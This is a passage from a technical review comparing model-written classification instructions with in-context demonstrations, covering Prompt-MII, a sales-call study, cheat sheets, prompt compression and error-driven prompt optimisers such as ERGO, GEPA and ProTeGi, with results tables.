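The claim doesn't hold on Qwen, where the best instruction scored 0.441 and 100 demonstrations scored 0.482. The instructions scored higher than demonstrations with 5 or 10 examples, about the same with 20, and significantly lower with 50 and 100. Matching the best instruction takes between 20 and 50 demonstrations, so the instruction uses about three to five times fewer tokens. That saving is still useful, but it means accepting lower accuracy than 50 or 100 demonstrations would give.

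The results for demonstrations may also be a little low. Xiao and colleagues limited prompts to 32,000 tokens and used as many demonstrations as would fit. In about a quarter of the datasets, demonstrations average more than 320 tokens, so the prompts labelled "100 demonstrations" often contained fewer.

Xiao and colleagues also didn't compare against a classifier fine-tuned on the same examples, in either the main experiments or the appendix. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning often did worse than in-context learning, but they didn't test this on the 90 datasets.

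The test datasets may resemble the training datasets. Xiao and colleagues found that only 70 of 19,800 test examples (0.35%) had inputs that exactly matched a training input. They also divided the test datasets into three groups by how similar their inputs were to the training data. With 20 examples, training raised the score by 0.09 to 0.10 in every group. However, the least similar group has only five datasets, and a check for exact copies would miss translated or reformatted versions of the same data.

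### What the trained model writes

The averages are near 0.4, but scores vary widely between datasets. In one dataset, the inputs are Reddit posts and the labels are the numbers 0 to 3. Given ten examples, the untrained Llama wrote instructions that defined 0 as a question, 1 as an opinion, 2 as spam and 3 as something off-topic. These categories are plausible for a forum but don't match the labels, and the instructions scored 0.241. In the examples, the posts labelled 0 were about building and upgrading computers. The trained model's instructions reflected this, assigned other subjects to 2 and 3 and anything unclear to 1, and scored 0.829. The ten examples scored 0.026 when used directly as demonstrations.

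For the Brazilian court decisions, the trained model listed the Portuguese phrases that mark an appeal as granted, partly granted or denied. Its instruction scored 0.937. The untrained model's instruction, which mentioned some of the same words but didn't assign each one to a label, scored 0.147. Xiao and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the gains are far larger than usual, but they show how much an instruction can add when a label's name gives little help.

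The trained model sometimes copies details from the examples into its instructions. For a dataset about stereotypes, its instruction listed "prisoners" as a clue to the label "profession", because one of the five examples was a sentence about prisoners. The instruction scored 0.930, so this did little harm, but a person reading it as a policy might object.

### Why more examples stop helping

The trained models do best with 20 examples and get worse with more, while results with demonstrations keep improving up to 100. Xiao and colleagues didn't test why, so the explanations here are conjecture, some better supported than others.

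The training mix may partly explain the decline with more examples, but it can't be the whole explanation because the untrained models decline too. By the published sampling rates, about 62% of the example sets used in training had five examples, 6% had fifty and none had a hundred. The meta-prompt was also limited to 4,096 tokens, so fifty examples would fit only if they averaged about 80 tokens or less. Without the training, Llama falls from 0.354 at 50 examples to 0.336 at 100, and Qwen peaks at 10.

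Small models may be bad at summarising long inputs. Xiao and colleagues suspect that writing a good instruction means taking in all of the examples together, which is harder than finding one fact in a long text. The best evidence comes from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that they used to write instructions for the small Qwen, without training it for the task. Its score rose from 0.386 with 5 examples to 0.465 with 100. Size alone doesn't seem to be enough, though, because Llama-3.1-405B, writing for the small Llama, peaked at 0.381 with 20 examples and scored 0.370 with 100.

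Prompt length could also matter. The trained Llama's prompts average 873 tokens with 5 examples and 956 with 100, so they are only about 10% longer with twenty times as many examples. About a fifth of the datasets have more than 20 labels. In these, going from 20 examples to 100 reveals new labels that each need a definition, and the inducing model may cut useful detail to make room for them.

Demonstrations don't have this problem, because each new one adds to the prompt without displacing the others. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion online, supports this part of the explanation. It reports that two-class tasks needed only 16 to 32 demonstrations before the gains tailed off, while tasks with more classes needed more. About seven in ten of the Prompt-MII datasets have at least three labels.

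Written rules also do well compared with very few examples when the inputs are images. In *Instruction Distillation*, a rule beat a single example image on five of seven benchmarks and matched it on the other two, perhaps because one image is often not typical of its class. A rule has less of an advantage once there are enough examples to show how a class varies.

### The wording of the meta-prompt

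Xiao and colleagues also tried the "friend" meta-prompt of 2022 on the untrained models. With 50 examples, it scored 0.287 on Llama. Llama's new meta-prompt raised this to 0.354, and training then raised it to 0.416. For Qwen the same steps went from 0.343 to 0.387 to 0.432. In both cases, rewording the request added about as much as two days of training. (With 100 examples this was still true of Llama, but for Qwen the new wording added only 0.011.)

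The best meta-prompt wording depends on the model. Llama scored 0.354 with its own meta-prompt and 0.301 with Qwen's, while Qwen scored 0.387 with its own and 0.356 with Llama's. These scores come from the same 90 datasets as the main results, so choosing the better meta-prompt for each model gave Prompt-MII an advantage, though only a slight one because there were just two to choose from.

### APE and GEPA on the same datasets

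Xiao and colleagues compared Prompt-MII with APE and with GEPA, a method in which a model revises a prompt after reading the errors that the prompt led to. The last column gives the approximate number of model calls needed to produce one instruction.

| Method | Llama, 50 examples | Llama, 100 | Qwen, 50 | Qwen, 100 | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label names only | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0 |
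| APE | 0.278 | 0.288 | 0.358 | 0.356 | 2,000 |
| GEPA | 0.296 | 0.299 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 150 |
| One attempt, untrained model | 0.354 | 0.336 | 0.387 | 0.371 | 1 |
| One attempt, trained model | 0.416 | 0.405 | 0.432 | 0.424 | 1 |

Both search methods did worse than a single attempt by the untrained model. Xiao and colleagues offer two hypotheses to explain this. A 7-billion-weight model may be too weak to reflect usefully on its own mistakes, and classification may require a view of the whole distribution, while these methods work from individual errors. The conference version adds two more hypotheses. A wrong label may give a model little to reflect on, and the three examples GEPA uses for each revision may be untypical.

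These explanations suit GEPA better than APE, which doesn't reflect on errors. APE's meta-prompt seems to be part of its problem. With the Prompt-MII meta-prompt on Qwen, APE's score at 100 examples rose from 0.356 to 0.384. That is higher than the untrained single attempt's 0.371, so Xiao and colleagues' statement that this version still did worse is true only at 50 examples. APE also had to choose among 90 candidates using 20 examples each, so luck must have decided many of the choices.

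With 100 labelled examples, GEPA used about 33 to revise the prompt and 67 to validate it, and it could make 150 scoring calls. If each call scores one example, as the description suggests, testing the starting prompt and one revision on the full validation set takes 134 calls. That leaves only 16 for the rest of the search, so the table is weak evidence about what GEPA can do.

### Writing for another model

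With 20 examples, the trained Llama's instructions worked well for Qwen, but the trained Qwen's worked poorly for Llama. The other settings showed the same pattern. Qwen's score never dropped by more than 0.022 when it used the trained Llama's instructions, while Llama scored about the same with the trained Qwen's instructions as with those written by an untrained Llama. Xiao and colleagues discuss only the Llama-to-Qwen result in their text and report the reverse in an appendix table. Llama may be worse at following long prompts, and Qwen's are about twice as long as Llama's, but nobody has tested this explanation.

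Xiao and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that "Training the writer beats scaling it". This is correct for Llama, where the trained 8-billion-weight model beat the untrained 405-billion one at every number of examples, but for Qwen it is correct only up to 20 examples. The untrained Qwen3-235B scored 0.461 with 50 examples and 0.465 with 100, higher than the small trained model at any setting. Someone with 100 labelled examples and access to a strong model might do better to ask that model for the instruction than to train a small one.

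### Follow-ups with newer models

Two papers from October 2026 describe prompt-writing models trained with GRPO and compare them with much stronger systems. Both papers use mainly reasoning problems, so neither repeats the test on the 90 datasets.

In *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write a rule, a short procedure and a statement of scope from a few examples. The table shows accuracy (%) on BIG-Bench tasks that differ from those used in training.

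| Model | Demonstrations | Own instruction, untrained | Own instruction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 23.0 | 48.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.0 | 28.0 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.3 | 38.3 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 61.7 | not trained |
| Gemini-3-flash | 84.0 | 78.7 | not trained |

All five models, including GPT-5, did worse with instructions they wrote without training than with demonstrations, so the weakness isn't confined to small models. After training, the three models that received it did better with their own instructions than with demonstrations. Training also made them slightly better at using demonstrations. This raised Qwen3-4B's score with demonstrations to 55.6, so a fairer estimate of the advantage it gets from its instructions is about seven points. As the executing model, Qwen3-4B scored 62% with instructions from a trained model of 4 billion weights and 57% with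 instructions from an untrained model of 32 billion.

Wang and colleagues adjusted their reward for the difficulty of the task and the executing model's confidence. When they used plain accuracy instead, the nearest equivalent of Prompt-MII's reward, the score fell from 63.0 to 56.7 on unfamiliar tasks and from 64.7 to 31.7 on familiar ones.

Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, object that a model trained like Prompt-MII gets no information about how the executing model behaves, so it can't tell which errors to correct. They gave their inducing model, Qwen3.5-9B, ten records of the executing model's attempts, each marked right or wrong. They trained it separately on each of three reasoning benchmarks, and on two of them its prompts scored higher than those written by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On puzzles, for example, its prompts scored 0.516, compared with 0.448 for GPT-5.6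 Sol's and 0.414 for Claude Opus 5's.

Its prompts, much like Prompt-MII's, transferred unevenly to other models. Singhal and colleagues found an average gain of 12.3 points on a larger model from the same family as the one used in training. On four models from other families, the average change ranged from a 1.2-point gain to a 3.4-point loss.

The test most relevant to classification is JustLogic, where the model reads some premises and labels a statement true, false or uncertain. The trained models, none of which had been trained on JustLogic, scored between 0.530 and 0.544, behind Claude Opus 5 at 0.554 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.596. GEPA scored highest, at 0.655, with a much larger budget and GPT-5.6 Sol making the revisions.

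That result supports Xiao and colleagues' first explanation, that GEPA needs a stronger model. It also counts against the idea that learning from individual errors can't work when the answer is only a label. However, JustLogic is an unusual classification task because its three labels have exact definitions, which the starting prompt already contains. GEPA therefore had to improve the reasoning but didn't have to work out what the labels meant.

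## Sales conversations with long examples

On the 90 Prompt-MII datasets, scores kept rising as the number of demonstrations grew to 100. But *Distilling Examples into Task Instructions* (Rotman, Kopilov and colleagues, 2026) found that on transcripts of sales calls, demonstrations lowered the average score, while instructions written from the same examples kept it steady. The researchers work at Gong, which sells software for analysing sales calls.

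### Fifty calls and five concepts

The data come from 50 English-language calls between businesses, each lasting 30 to 90 minutes. Three annotators marked every passage in which the customer talked about one of five concepts: business goals, decision criteria (the standards for judging a product), decision makers, the decision-making process, and pain points (problems the customer wants to solve). The researchers cut the calls into snippets of five consecutive turns, which average about 260 to 300 words. A snippet is positive for a concept if it contains at least one passage marked for that concept.

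Each concept is a separate yes-or-no task, with 200 snippets for training and 200 from other calls for testing. Three of the tasks have about as many positives as negatives, but only 35 of the 200 test snippets mention a decision maker.

In one pain-point snippet, the customer complains that half the engineers spend their time fixing password problems. The snippet also covers a planned workshop and the seller's questions about urgency. A demonstration includes the whole conversation and the label "positive", but doesn't show which sentence is the reason for the label.

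The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3, Mistral Large and Mistral Small, all now several generations old. Each received 0, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 labelled examples, and the results are averages over five random draws. Every prompt also contained a short statement of intent, such as "the prospect discusses their pain points in the context of the purchasing process".

### Criteria and descriptions

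The same model wrote the instructions and followed them. The instructions came in two forms. *Criteria* are two lists of five to ten conditions each, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent. The meta-prompt required each condition to reflect at least two of the examples. For the concept "business goals", one of Sonnet's negative criteria covers customers who discuss pricing or contract terms without relating them to broader goals. A *description* is short prose about the concept and its limits. Sonnet's description of business goals covers what customers want to achieve with a product, and excludes small talk and stretches where only the seller speaks.

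Rotman and colleagues also had the models turn finished descriptions into criteria and vice versa. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over all models and concepts.

| What the prompt contains | No examples | 100 examples | Tokens at 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 71.5 | 60.7 | about 25,000 |
| Description | 71.5 | 72.6 | under 200 |
| Criteria | 69.3 | 70.3 | under 600 |
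| Criteria written from a description | 69.3 | 72.2 | under 600 |

Descriptions written from criteria scored 71.3 with 100 examples, less than those written directly. Criteria improved when the model wrote a description first, so prose seems to be the better starting point. AUC ranks the methods slightly differently, with both kinds of criteria at about 76, both kinds of description just below that, and demonstrations at 69.3. (The prompt asks for a label and no score, so this AUC is presumably just the average recall of the two classes.)

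### One point from a hundred examples

With 100 labelled examples, descriptions beat demonstrations by 11.9 points. Most of that gap comes from demonstrations getting worse, although Rotman and colleagues present it as the benefit of extracting knowledge from the examples. A description the model writes from the one-line intent alone already scores 71.5, and 100 examples add 1.1 points. The decline in demonstrations accounts for the other 10.8.

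The results for criteria are weaker still. Criteria written from 100 examples score 70.3, below the 71.5 that the models reach with only the one-line intent. Criteria score highest, at 71.9, when written from 25 examples.

The gain of 1.1 points could be due to chance, since the five test sets contain only 1,000 snippets in total. But the scores for descriptions rise at almost every step (71.5, 71.9, 72.0, 72.5, 72.3, 72.6), so there may be a small real effect. Either way, a sales team using these models could have done about as well on average by writing one sentence, without labelling any examples.

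The labels probably added so little for two reasons. "Pain points" and "decision makers" are standard sales terms that the models had already learned. The meta-prompts also called for text that was "as general as possible", which makes the model less likely to record an unusual boundary that only the examples show.

The averages combine results that differed by model and concept. Rotman and colleagues write that demonstrations got worse in all their experiments, but they note an exception in the appendix for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the five models. On pain points, scores ranged from about 55 to 75 depending on the method, with descriptions clearly ahead. On the decision-making process, criteria did best and kept improving with more examples.

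### Why demonstrations hurt here

Prompts of the same length have helped elsewhere, so length alone may not explain the problem. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) used short texts, such as bank customers' questions to be sorted into 77 types. On five datasets, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama 2 by an average of 36.8 points. A thousand of the banking demonstrations take up about 27,000 tokens, slightly more than 100 sales snippets do.

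Bertsch and colleagues suggest that a model given many demonstrations mostly looks up similar ones, without working out a general rule. Their evidence is that accuracy barely changed when they stopped distant demonstrations from influencing each other. Looking up similar demonstrations works well for a one-line question about a lost card, because a thousand banking questions probably include several very like it. It works badly for a conversation of nearly 300 words in which one sentence decides the label and the rest is about a different company's business.

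*AdapShot* (2026) describes a similar distinction made by Zou and colleagues. Models coped with 64,000 tokens when a task needed only the most similar examples, but some got worse at 16,000 tokens when a task needed all the examples.

Demonstrations also show a model which labels exist. Bertsch and colleagues tested two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, on a dataset with 151 labels. Accuracy levelled off early, and part of the gain came from the models inventing fewer labels. Demonstrations can't help in this way when the only labels are "positive" and "negative".

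None of this explains why the score should fall below its starting point. One possible reason is that the demonstrations interfere with each other. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested whether small models could find a four-digit code in a long text. With up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text around the code, one model was still right at least 96% of the time. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the surrounding text consisted of similar statements, some of which gave a different code for the same item. Sales snippets resemble each other and carry opposite labels, so they might interfere similarly, although finding a code is a far simpler task than judging a conversation.

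Length may still hurt performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports losses of 13.9% to 85% on mathematics, question answering and coding, even when the models could retrieve everything they needed. The losses remained when the researchers hid the added text from the model. Liu objects that hiding text leaves gaps in the position numbers, which never occur in training. But Liu also found that adding blank space cut one small model's score on a general knowledge test from 59.1% to 36.0%. Length therefore seems to matter more for reasoning than for finding a fact, and the sales prompts required reasoning before the label.

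The layout of the prompt may also have contributed to the loss. Rotman and colleagues put all the positive examples before all the negative ones. They write that this order did better in early experiments, but not what they compared it with or how many examples they used. Bertsch and colleagues found that grouping examples by label lowered the score of a version of Llama 2 by 25.7 points with 1,169 demonstrations, but by very little with a few. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongICLBench*, measured drops of 20.3% for GPT-4-turbo and 22.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro with 123 demonstrations. If grouping also lowered performance on the sales prompts, shuffling the examples would recover part of the loss at no extra cost.

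Results also depend heavily on the model. One of Li and colleagues' datasets has examples of 226 tokens, close to the sales snippets' average of 236. Increasing the number of these examples from 36 to 180 raised GPT-4-turbo's score from 42.9 to 57.7. Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 16.8 to 30.3 and then fell to zero, perhaps because its answers were no longer in the required format. (English text usually has more tokens than words, so Rotman and colleagues probably counted the words in the sales snippets before they anonymised and simplified them.)

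Results from 2026 are just as divided:

- In *QCalEval* (2026), where models classify plots from quantum experiments, five examples raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 44.4 to 84.7. All five Qwen3.5 models did best with one example and then declined, including the largest.
- Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, sorted news articles into four classes. Eight examples raised GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 from 0.845 to 0.897, while a single example lowered Llama 4 Scout's from 0.877 to 0.695. One news article is too short for length to be the cause.
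- *LAMUS* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B fell from 67.2% with no examples to 53.9% with 100 when classifying passages from court decisions. Its authors blame a mismatch between general legal examples and the language of Texas criminal courts.

Newer models also lose accuracy as inputs get longer. *General Decision Models* (2026) found this in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. Jev scored 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% at around 20,000. A current model would probably lose less on the sales calls than Mistral Small did, but comparing 0, 10 and 100 demonstrations would be sensible before paying for the longest prompt.

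### When the examples do help

In the sales study, the demonstrations did not help the models on average, so the study can't show whether an instruction preserves what many demonstrations teach. For *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) chose eight reasoning tasks on which many demonstrations did help. GPT-4.1 read 100 or 150 worked examples and wrote a "cheat sheet". The prompt then contained the cheat sheet instead of the worked examples, plus two examples to show the answer format.

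| Prompt | Average accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 demonstrations | 87.1% | 2,334 |
| 100 or 150 demonstrations | 91.0% | 42,461 |
| Cheat sheet and 2 demonstrations | 90.0% | 2,036 |

The cheat sheet kept about three-quarters of the gain at a twentieth of the length. Its meta-prompt was nearly the opposite of the one for the sales calls. It instructed the model to pick the examples it found hardest, leave out anything easy, and write "specific, detailed points" about the hard ones. That may be why the cheat sheet kept more of the information in the examples, though the tasks differ too much to be sure.

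The cheat sheet also saved time. On one task, running the test set took 159 seconds with the cheat sheet and 288 seconds with 150 demonstrations, even though the provider cached the repeated text. The model still has to attend to the whole cached prompt for every token it generates.

On a mathematics test, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 86.3% with 8 demonstrations to 82.3% with 400, but it scored 88.0% with a cheat sheet. Together with the sales results, this suggests that a written instruction is the safer choice when nobody knows whether more demonstrations will help.

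### Pruned text and learned vectors

Rotman and colleagues also tried shortening the prompt without writing an instruction. Two of their methods delete half of the tokens and leave the rest unchanged. One of these, Selective Context, removes the most predictable words from the examples. With this method, the score fell from 71.4 with no examples to 62.1 with 100, only 1.4 points higher than with the full text. Having a model summarise each example in three to five sentences gave a score of 64.7, still well below the score with no examples.

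The other pruning method, LLMLingua-2, scored below 50 throughout. However, it pruned the entire prompt, including the task description, and it already scored 46.4 with no examples. This comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well it compresses demonstrations.

*MemCom* takes a different approach and turns the demonstrations into vectors, the lists of numbers that a model uses internally to represent text. Khatri, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning*, describe how it works:

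1. A copy of the executing model reads all the demonstrations.
2. A second copy processes a much smaller set of "memory tokens", which don't correspond to words. At each layer of the network, these tokens collect information from the first copy's representation of the demonstrations at the same layer.
3. The executing model, with its weights unchanged, reads a new input and consults the memory tokens in place of the demonstrations.

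Earlier methods of this type passed on only the last layer's output. A separate summary for each layer gives the executing model something closer to what it would have had from the full text.

Khatri and colleagues compressed 6,000 tokens of demonstrations to 768 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Over five classification tasks, the model averaged 81.0% accuracy with the compressed demonstrations, 85.6% with all the demonstrations uncompressed, and 69.6% with only as many as fit in 768 tokens. Results were less consistent for a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. On one task with 64 labels, eightfold compression cut its accuracy from 78% to 36%.

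People can't read or correct the resulting vectors, which work only with the model they were made for. Training a compressor took 80 to 160 billion tokens of general text, although it can then compress demonstrations for any task. The method also needs access to the model's internal layers, which commercial providers don't normally give. Khatri and colleagues tested it on demonstrations of about 20 to 27 tokens each, so it's unclear how it would handle long conversations, where a single sentence can decide the label.

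### Moving instructions to smaller models

Rotman and colleagues also gave Claude Haiku 3 the instructions written by Sonnet 3.7, and gave Mistral Small those written by Mistral Large. Criteria from the larger models raised the smaller models' scores, but descriptions lowered them. The researchers suggest that short, separate rules suit any model, while prose is more closely tied to the style of the model that wrote it.

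This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from only two pairs of models. In Honda and colleagues' study, cheat sheets written by GPT-4.1 helped Gemini 2.0 Flash on most of the tasks. *What Question Did You Answer?* (2026), a study of how to assess calls to contact centres, found that small models gained more from evaluation plans refined with a large model of a different family. Rotman and colleagues tried only pairs from the same family.

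### What five people changed

Rotman and colleagues also asked five people to edit the criteria and descriptions that Sonnet had written from 25 examples. The editors could add, delete or reword anything, as long as the result stayed reasonably close to the original. Sonnet then classified the test snippets with each version.

| Version | Criteria | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's original | 77.9 | 79.8 |
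| Editor 1 | 80.6 | 81.8 |
| Editor 2 | 75.6 | 79.8 |
| Editor 3 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Editor 4 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| Editor 5 | 77.9 | 80.8 |

The average gain was just under one point for each form. This is modest, but it took only some editing and is similar to what 100 labelled examples added to descriptions in the main experiment.

The concept of pain points shows how much a good edit can improve the score. Sonnet's criteria had limited the concept to difficulties with the customer's "current purchasing process, systems, or vendors" and to inefficiencies that affected purchasing decisions. Editor 1 changed "purchasing process" to "solutions" and cut the condition about purchasing decisions, and the score rose from 73.2 to 83.0. Editor 2 kept the restrictions but changed "prospect" to "potential customer" and "challenges" to "struggles", and the score fell to 71.9.

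The mistake probably came from the one-line intent, which mentions pain points "in the context of the purchasing process". Sonnet seems to have interpreted this as problems with purchasing, and 25 labelled examples didn't correct it. The annotators had labelled the snippet about engineers who spend their time fixing passwords as positive, even though it has nothing to do with purchasing.

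## Decision rules learned from classification errors

In the sales study, Sonnet got no feedback on which snippets its criteria misclassified, which may be why it never corrected its misreading of "purchasing process". In error-driven induction, the executing model classifies labelled examples with the current instruction, and the inducing model then revises the instruction based on the mistakes.

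### Textual "gradients" and ERGO

An early form is ProTeGi, which Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, tested on four classification tasks. It starts from a short prompt and repeats these steps:

1. The executing model classifies 64 training examples.
2. A model receives the prompt with four of the mistakes at a time and gives reasons why the prompt could have led to them.
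3. The model rewrites the prompt to deal with each reason, then paraphrases the result to produce more candidates.
4. ProTeGi scores the candidates on small samples, spends more of its budget on the promising ones, and keeps the best four.

Pryzant and colleagues call the reasons "gradients". In ordinary training, a gradient is a list of numbers that shows which way to change the weights to increase the error, and training moves them the opposite way. In ProTeGi, a gradient is a sentence describing what is wrong with the prompt, and the rewrite should correct that problem.

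Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, put wrong answers in the feedback used to rewrite prompts for three reasoning tests and found no significant drop in the accuracy of the final prompts. They suspect that the rewrites mostly add general advice, such as to reason step by step. One of their best prompts, for a set of logic puzzles, included the instruction never to settle for "unknown". That instruction came from a mistaken critique of a puzzle where one answer was in fact unknown, but it raised the score because the model had been answering "unknown" too often. A higher score therefore doesn't show that the critique behind a rewrite was correct.

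General advice can't reveal a private labelling convention, though, so the content of the errors should matter more in classification. Cui, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Errors to Rules*, designed a method for this called ERGO (Error-Guided Optimization). Its starting prompt only lists the labels and tells the model to choose one. ERGO shuffles about 200 training examples, divides them into batches of 20, and goes through the batches once:

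1. The executing model classifies the next batch with the current prompt.
2. The meta-prompt shows the inducing model both the mistakes and the correct answers. Without the correct answers, according to Cui and colleagues, the model stretches a new rule too far and breaks cases that already worked.
3. The inducing model diagnoses which classes the classifier confuses and why, writes decision rules to separate them, and rewrites the whole prompt.
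4. ERGO scores the new prompt on about 100 validation examples.

After up to ten rounds, ERGO returns the prompt with the best validation score. Each round starts from the latest prompt, even if an earlier one scored higher, so a bad rewrite can affect later rounds. The meta-prompt in the appendix is vaguer than these steps suggest. Its instructions are to give critical feedback, suggest improvements and write a new prompt without changing the labels or output format.

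In a rerun on identical data, ERGO averaged 84.7% and ProTeGi 83.5%, although ProTeGi made nearly eight times as many model calls. ProTeGi rewrites only the instruction, while ERGO can also add demonstrations, so ERGO's higher score could come from the demonstrations, better diagnosis, or both.

### Four methods with the same average

The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on eight datasets, with five runs on each. One baseline placed 20 random demonstrations in the prompt. Another grouped the training examples by meaning and chose 20 from across the groups. The researchers also ran DSPy, a software toolkit, with an optimiser called MIPROv2. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024) describes the original version, MIPRO, which prepares several instructions and sets of demonstrations in advance, then uses a statistical model of past scores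 to choose which combinations to try.

The table gives test accuracy (%).

| Dataset and number of classes | Random demonstrations | Diverse demonstrations | APE | DSPy | GEPA | ERGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, question types (6) | 87.8 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 85.3 | 90.0 |
| CLINC150, requests to an assistant (150) | 93.0 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 94.4 |
| RTE, whether one text implies another (2) | 91.8 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
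| Ethos, hate speech (2) | 85.6 | 85.4 | 63.4 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 88.1 |
| Yahoo, question topics (10) | 73.3 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 73.9 | 72.9 | 71.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups, forum posts (20) | 69.9 | 70.8 | 67.7 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 66.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, film reviews (2) | 93.2 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.8 |
| MASSIVE, voice commands (60) | 90.1 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 87.8 |
| Average | 85.6 | 85.6 | 82.2 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.6 |

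The averages for ERGO, diverse demonstrations, DSPy and GEPA don't differ significantly. Only APE did significantly worse, and it had just five candidate instructions to choose from. Some of the wins are tiny, such as ERGO's 0.2-point lead on RTE, which amounts to less than one answer per run on the 157 test items.

ERGO made large gains over its starting prompt on only two datasets. In a separate set of runs, average accuracy rose from 80.3% with the starting prompt to 85.6% with ERGO. Accuracy rose by 18.1 points on TREC and 24.3 on Ethos, while the changes on the other six datasets cancelled out. On Yahoo, 20 Newsgroups and MASSIVE, ERGO's final prompt did worse than the bare list of labels. DSPy's search found nothing better than the default instruction in 35% of its runs.

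ERGO also uses more labelled data than the demonstration baselines, with about 200 training examples and 100 validation examples compared with their 20. Cui and colleagues call 20 demonstrations a practical ceiling, but Bertsch and colleagues found gains with up to 1,000 when the texts were short. Nobody has compared ERGO with a baseline that uses 200 demonstrations on these datasets.

### TREC and the companies that count as people

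TREC sorts questions by the type of answer they need, such as a location or a number. Questions about companies, armies and bands belong to the class "human beings", but Sonnet tends to put them under "entities", which is a reasonable guess from the class names.

In the third batch of one run, Sonnet misclassified the question "What Japanese electronics company was named for a coastal city?" as "entities". The inducing model attributed the error to the classifier treating companies as things, and added a rule that questions asking for a company, organisation, band or team belong to "human beings". Cui and colleagues report that the rule corrected the classification of more than 25 test questions. GEPA had produced a narrower rule that covered only organisations that had done something, so it missed questions such as which party Winston Churchill belonged to.

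*Learning Question Classifiers* (Li and Roth, 2002) defined the classes and divided HUMAN into individuals, titles, descriptions and groups. The dataset's Hugging Face page defines a group as a "Group or organization of persons". Someone with this documentation could have written the rule without any labelled examples. ERGO is more useful when the documentation is missing, as it often is for an old support archive.

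Demonstrations also conveyed most of the convention. The 20 diverse demonstrations scored 89.3%, and ERGO's lead of 0.7 points is about three of the 451 test questions. Even in this best example of a successful rule, some classes got worse. ERGO scored 5.5 points higher than the demonstrations on "human beings" and 3.6 higher on "description", but 3.4 lower on "locations" and 4.4 lower on "abbreviation".

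### CLINC150 and actions versus status

Many of CLINC150's 150 classes come in similar pairs. A request to set up a reminder for a baby shower belongs to "reminder_update", while a question about existing reminders belongs to "reminder". A question about how the user's bank account got frozen belongs to "account_blocked", because "freeze_account" is for requests to freeze an account.

After a single mistake, ERGO wrote a rule that separates creating or changing something from asking about it. Cui and colleagues found that this distinction helped with reminders, calendars and blocked accounts. A rule like this can cover pairs of classes that never appeared in the batch, which is useful because a batch of 20 examples can include at most 20 of the 150 classes.

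Over five runs, the classifier made 125 errors with ERGO and 157 with the diverse demonstrations. Mistaking "reminder_update" for "reminder" caused 15 of the 157, and ERGO eliminated that mistake. This one confusion therefore accounts for about half of ERGO's advantage, and there is weaker evidence that the rule corrected many others.

The demonstrations were also at a disadvantage here because 20 of them cover only 13% of the classes. The training set contained one short request for each class, so all 150 would have fitted easily in the prompt and made the comparison fairer.

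### Ethos and the difference between swearing and targeting

*ETHOS* (Mollas, Chrysopoulou and colleagues, 2020) used crowdworkers to validate the labels on its YouTube and Reddit comments. Sonnet scored only 63.4% with its starting prompt, apparently because it classified too many offensive comments as hate speech. In this dataset, a comment that swears and calls for everyone to be killed is not hate speech if it doesn't target a group.

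ERGO found this boundary in stages. After nine mistakes in the first batch, it wrote that hate speech "requires BOTH targeting based on identity AND dehumanization/threats". Accuracy in that run rose from 68% to 86.8%. After six mistakes in the next batch, it added a rule that dismissing a condition in abstract terms doesn't target the people who have it. After four more mistakes, it added that occupation and economic status are not protected characteristics, and accuracy reached 88.6%.

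Sonnet could probably make these distinctions already and needed the labels only to determine which definition applied. ProTeGi provided some support for this in 2023. It rewrote a prompt for Ethos to ask whether a text targets people for their religion, gender or other characteristics, although its feedback on the old prompt (the "gradient") was about sarcasm. Pryzant and colleagues concluded that the model had not used the feedback and had redefined hate speech from prior knowledge.

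The rules are easy to check, which is valuable for something as contentious as hate speech. A moderator can see that ERGO's definition is narrow, and it misses some gendered slurs that GEPA's broader definition catches. But the rules weren't necessary for a high score, since DSPy reached 88.4% without them, against ERGO's 88.1%.

### 20 Newsgroups, where rules lose

ERGO scored 66.8% on 20 Newsgroups, and the diverse demonstrations scored 70.8%. The task is to identify which of 20 online discussion groups a post came from. Several groups overlap, and a post from one group may contain words typical of another.

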